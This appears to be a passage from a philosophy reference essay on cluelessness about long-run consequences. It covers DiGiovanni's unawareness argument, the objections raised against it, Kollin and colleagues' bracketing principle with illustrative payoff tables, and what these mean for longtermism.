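DiGiovanni gives two reasons why the second kind of range should be so wide. First, the outcomes people have thought of may be a biased sample. Someone who likes to act may think mostly of the good an action could do, while someone cautious may think mostly of the harm. Second, these outcomes are too vague to value precisely, because any description short enough to reason about covers both very good and very bad futures.

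DiGiovanni argues against assuming that the unknown effects cancel in expectation here too, because each discovery of a new effect upsets the balance. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of AI systems that may have feelings, and then realises that public sympathy could help a hostile AI to take power. This should probably make them more pessimistic about effects they still haven't thought of, but it is unclear how much more. Even if the unknown effects were balanced before anyone had discovered any of them, people have since made many such discoveries, and the campaigner would need to know how far each one shifts the balance.

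DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the whole argument as three premises:

1. To prefer an action for the sake of everyone's good, an agent needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of itself, able to add up all the consequences, would rate that action higher.
2. If the agent's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, it has no grounds to expect a higher, lower or equal rating.
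3. Everyone's understanding of an action's total consequences is that coarse.

It follows that we can't justify preferring any action to another on those grounds. DiGiovanni argues that being forced to choose between two actions doesn't change this, because it isn't a reason to think that either is better.

Critics have challenged several parts of the argument. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that the first premise concerns what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and that one can infer this indirectly. For instance, a patient who cannot list a treatment's effects may still have good reason to expect that a specialist would prefer it. This is a fair point about medicine, where specialists have a track record, but it is less clear what could serve as a similar guide to the total effects of a donation over all future time.

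*Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats the problem as one of limited computation. The agent makes an allowance for what it hasn't thought of, and stops looking once further discoveries are sufficiently unlikely to reverse its verdict. The remaining uncertainty is ordinary, and a single probability may be enough to represent it. This works very well for the hut. But when the aim is everyone's good over all time, the agent would have to estimate how likely a reversal is, and DiGiovanni thinks the record is discouraging because people who try to do good on this scale keep finding considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions.

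A third objection is that the argument would make agents clueless about everything, since nobody thinks of every outcome even when buying a house. DiGiovanni answers that agents are clueless only when their comparison of the options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In everyday decisions, people usually understand the causes fairly well or have succeeded in similar situations before, which keeps the range of plausible details narrow enough to compare the options.

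### Setting aside what is unclear

Many people would still say that buying bed nets is better than paying for a sick child's treat, whatever they think about population growth. Kollin and colleagues try to justify this judgement with a principle they call *bracketing*, which says that an agent should set aside the effects it is clueless about and decide based on the others.

They illustrate it with a donor choosing between bed nets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Their numbers are only illustrative:

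| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor grants the wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3, so the wish is worth 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If the donor buys nets, the probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, so the nets are worth between 15 and −60. Taking everyone into account, the donor can't say which is better. But the nets are better for the first child, the wish is better for the second, and only the comparison for future people is unclear. Under bracketing, the donor sets future people aside and compares 10 with 1, and so should buy the nets.

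The principle doesn't let an agent ignore every effect whose probability is unclear. Suppose the person at the hut, who puts the probability of a nest between 0.2 and 0.6, applies the principle to parts of their own night. Heating improves the evening by 6 points after the bill, but the expected loss from the wasps is between 2.8 and 8.4 points. The person can't set this loss aside, because heating clearly makes things worse in that respect even though it is unclear by how much. The total therefore remains indeterminate, and bracketing gives no answer.

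Kollin and colleagues distinguish two versions. On *bottom-up* bracketing, the agent sets aside each individual for whom the comparison is unclear and adds up the results for the rest. On *top-down* bracketing, it looks for the largest groups whose combined result is clear, and prefers an action if it is at least as good for all of those groups and better for at least one. Both versions favour the nets, but they disagree about this case, in which the agent has no idea how probable either state of the world is:

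| | Values for three people in state 1 | Values for three people in state 2 | Total in either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Action B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

A is clearly better for the first person, but it is unclear which option is better for each of the others. Bottom-up bracketing therefore favours A, although B does more good in total whatever happens. Top-down bracketing favours B, because the largest group with a clear result is all three people together. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

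The pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) defends the other version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, arguing that the first person could object to B, but neither of the others has an overall reason to object to A, and only individual people have interests. The argument is appealing, but choosing A is certain to deprive one of the others of 20 points so that the other can have 10 and the first person 1. The one who loses out will have a strong complaint, and the agent's ignorance of who that will be seems a poor reason to discount it.

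### Difficulties for bracketing

Both versions can rank actions in a circle. Suppose one person gets 2 points from action A, 1 from B and 0 from C, whatever happens. A second person's points depend on which of two states holds, and the probability of each is completely unknown. A gives them 2 in the first state or 10 in the second, B gives 20 or 2, and C gives 10 or 20. It is unclear whether A or B is better for the second person, so A ranks above B because it gives the first person one more point. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C is better than A for the second person in both states, by enough to outweigh the first person's loss, so C ranks above A.

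An agent with such a circular ranking might pay to swap one option for another until it is back where it started. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues have the agent first discard every plan that it can fault by comparing total consequences in the ordinary way, then use bracketing only to choose among the rest. They admit that their method may undervalue information. An agent that sets future people aside today may see no reason to pay for research that would show how to help them.

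How the agent divides up the effects also matters. In a passage that Impartial Partially quotes, DiGiovanni points out that a donor could claim to be sure that nets save lives and clueless about everything else, but could equally claim to be sure only that nets make one particular happy future less likely. These divisions lead to opposite conclusions about whether to donate. Impartial Partially proposes dividing effects only by person, and considering everything that might happen to each person before setting anyone aside.

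One problem with this is that actions change who exists. If never existing counts as a value of zero, a possible person who would have a happy life is clearly better off under the action that might create them. The agent then can't set that person aside, and huge numbers of such people under each action could again make it unclear which action is better overall. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing effects by regions of space and time instead. That may well give more definite advice, but it is hard to see why a region should matter apart from the people in it.

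DiGiovanni doubts that a verdict reached by bracketing makes buying nets as urgent as it would be if the remote effects cancelled. Impartial Partially replies that if a fair coin decided between an enormous remote benefit and an equally enormous remote harm, people would still think it urgent to save the child. But in the coin case the agent has weighed the remote effects and found that they come to zero, while an agent who brackets them has been unable to weigh them. Some loss of confidence therefore seems reasonable.

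### Who has this problem

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people now over *longtermism*, roughly the view that actions' effects on the far future matter most. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who have defended longtermism, doubt that the probabilities are vague enough to undermine it. They think, for instance, that no reasonable range would include a probability on which spending $100 on reducing risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives. Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident because such efforts can backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, suggests that far-future effects may outweigh all others in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. If so, cluelessness about the far future should also undermine fewer decisions.

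An agent that cares only about its own limited desires mostly avoids the problem of distant effects. If the person at the hut wants only a warm night, a small bill, sleeping wasps and clean air next door, then on an instrumentalist view they have no reason to think about who is born in the next century. DiGiovanni likewise limits the conclusion to people whose values extend very far, and says that rules against dishonesty or a desire to be compassionate can still guide someone who is clueless about total consequences.

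But limited desires don't fully protect an agent from complex cluelessness. Greaves finds it in choosing a degree, accepting a job or deciding whether to have children, where there are good reasons on each side and no agreed way of weighing them. It remains even if the person cares only about their own family. Most people accept some arbitrariness in these choices without much distress, which Greaves takes as a sign that either donors worry too much or something else explains their discomfort. One difference is that someone who cares only about their family can often learn from a choice and correct it while the consequences they care about are still unfolding, whereas someone who cares about all future people will never see most of the results.

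Many people have desires of both kinds. Suppose the person at the hut also cares about everyone's good, and can say only that the expected change in it from heating is between −1,000 and +1,000 points. If they count each of these points as a thousandth of one of their own, the heater's 1.8 becomes a range from 0.8 to 2.8, and they should still use it. If they count each as a hundredth, the range is from −8.2 to 11.8, and they can't say whether to heat the hut unless they narrow the range or have a good reason to set the distant effects aside.
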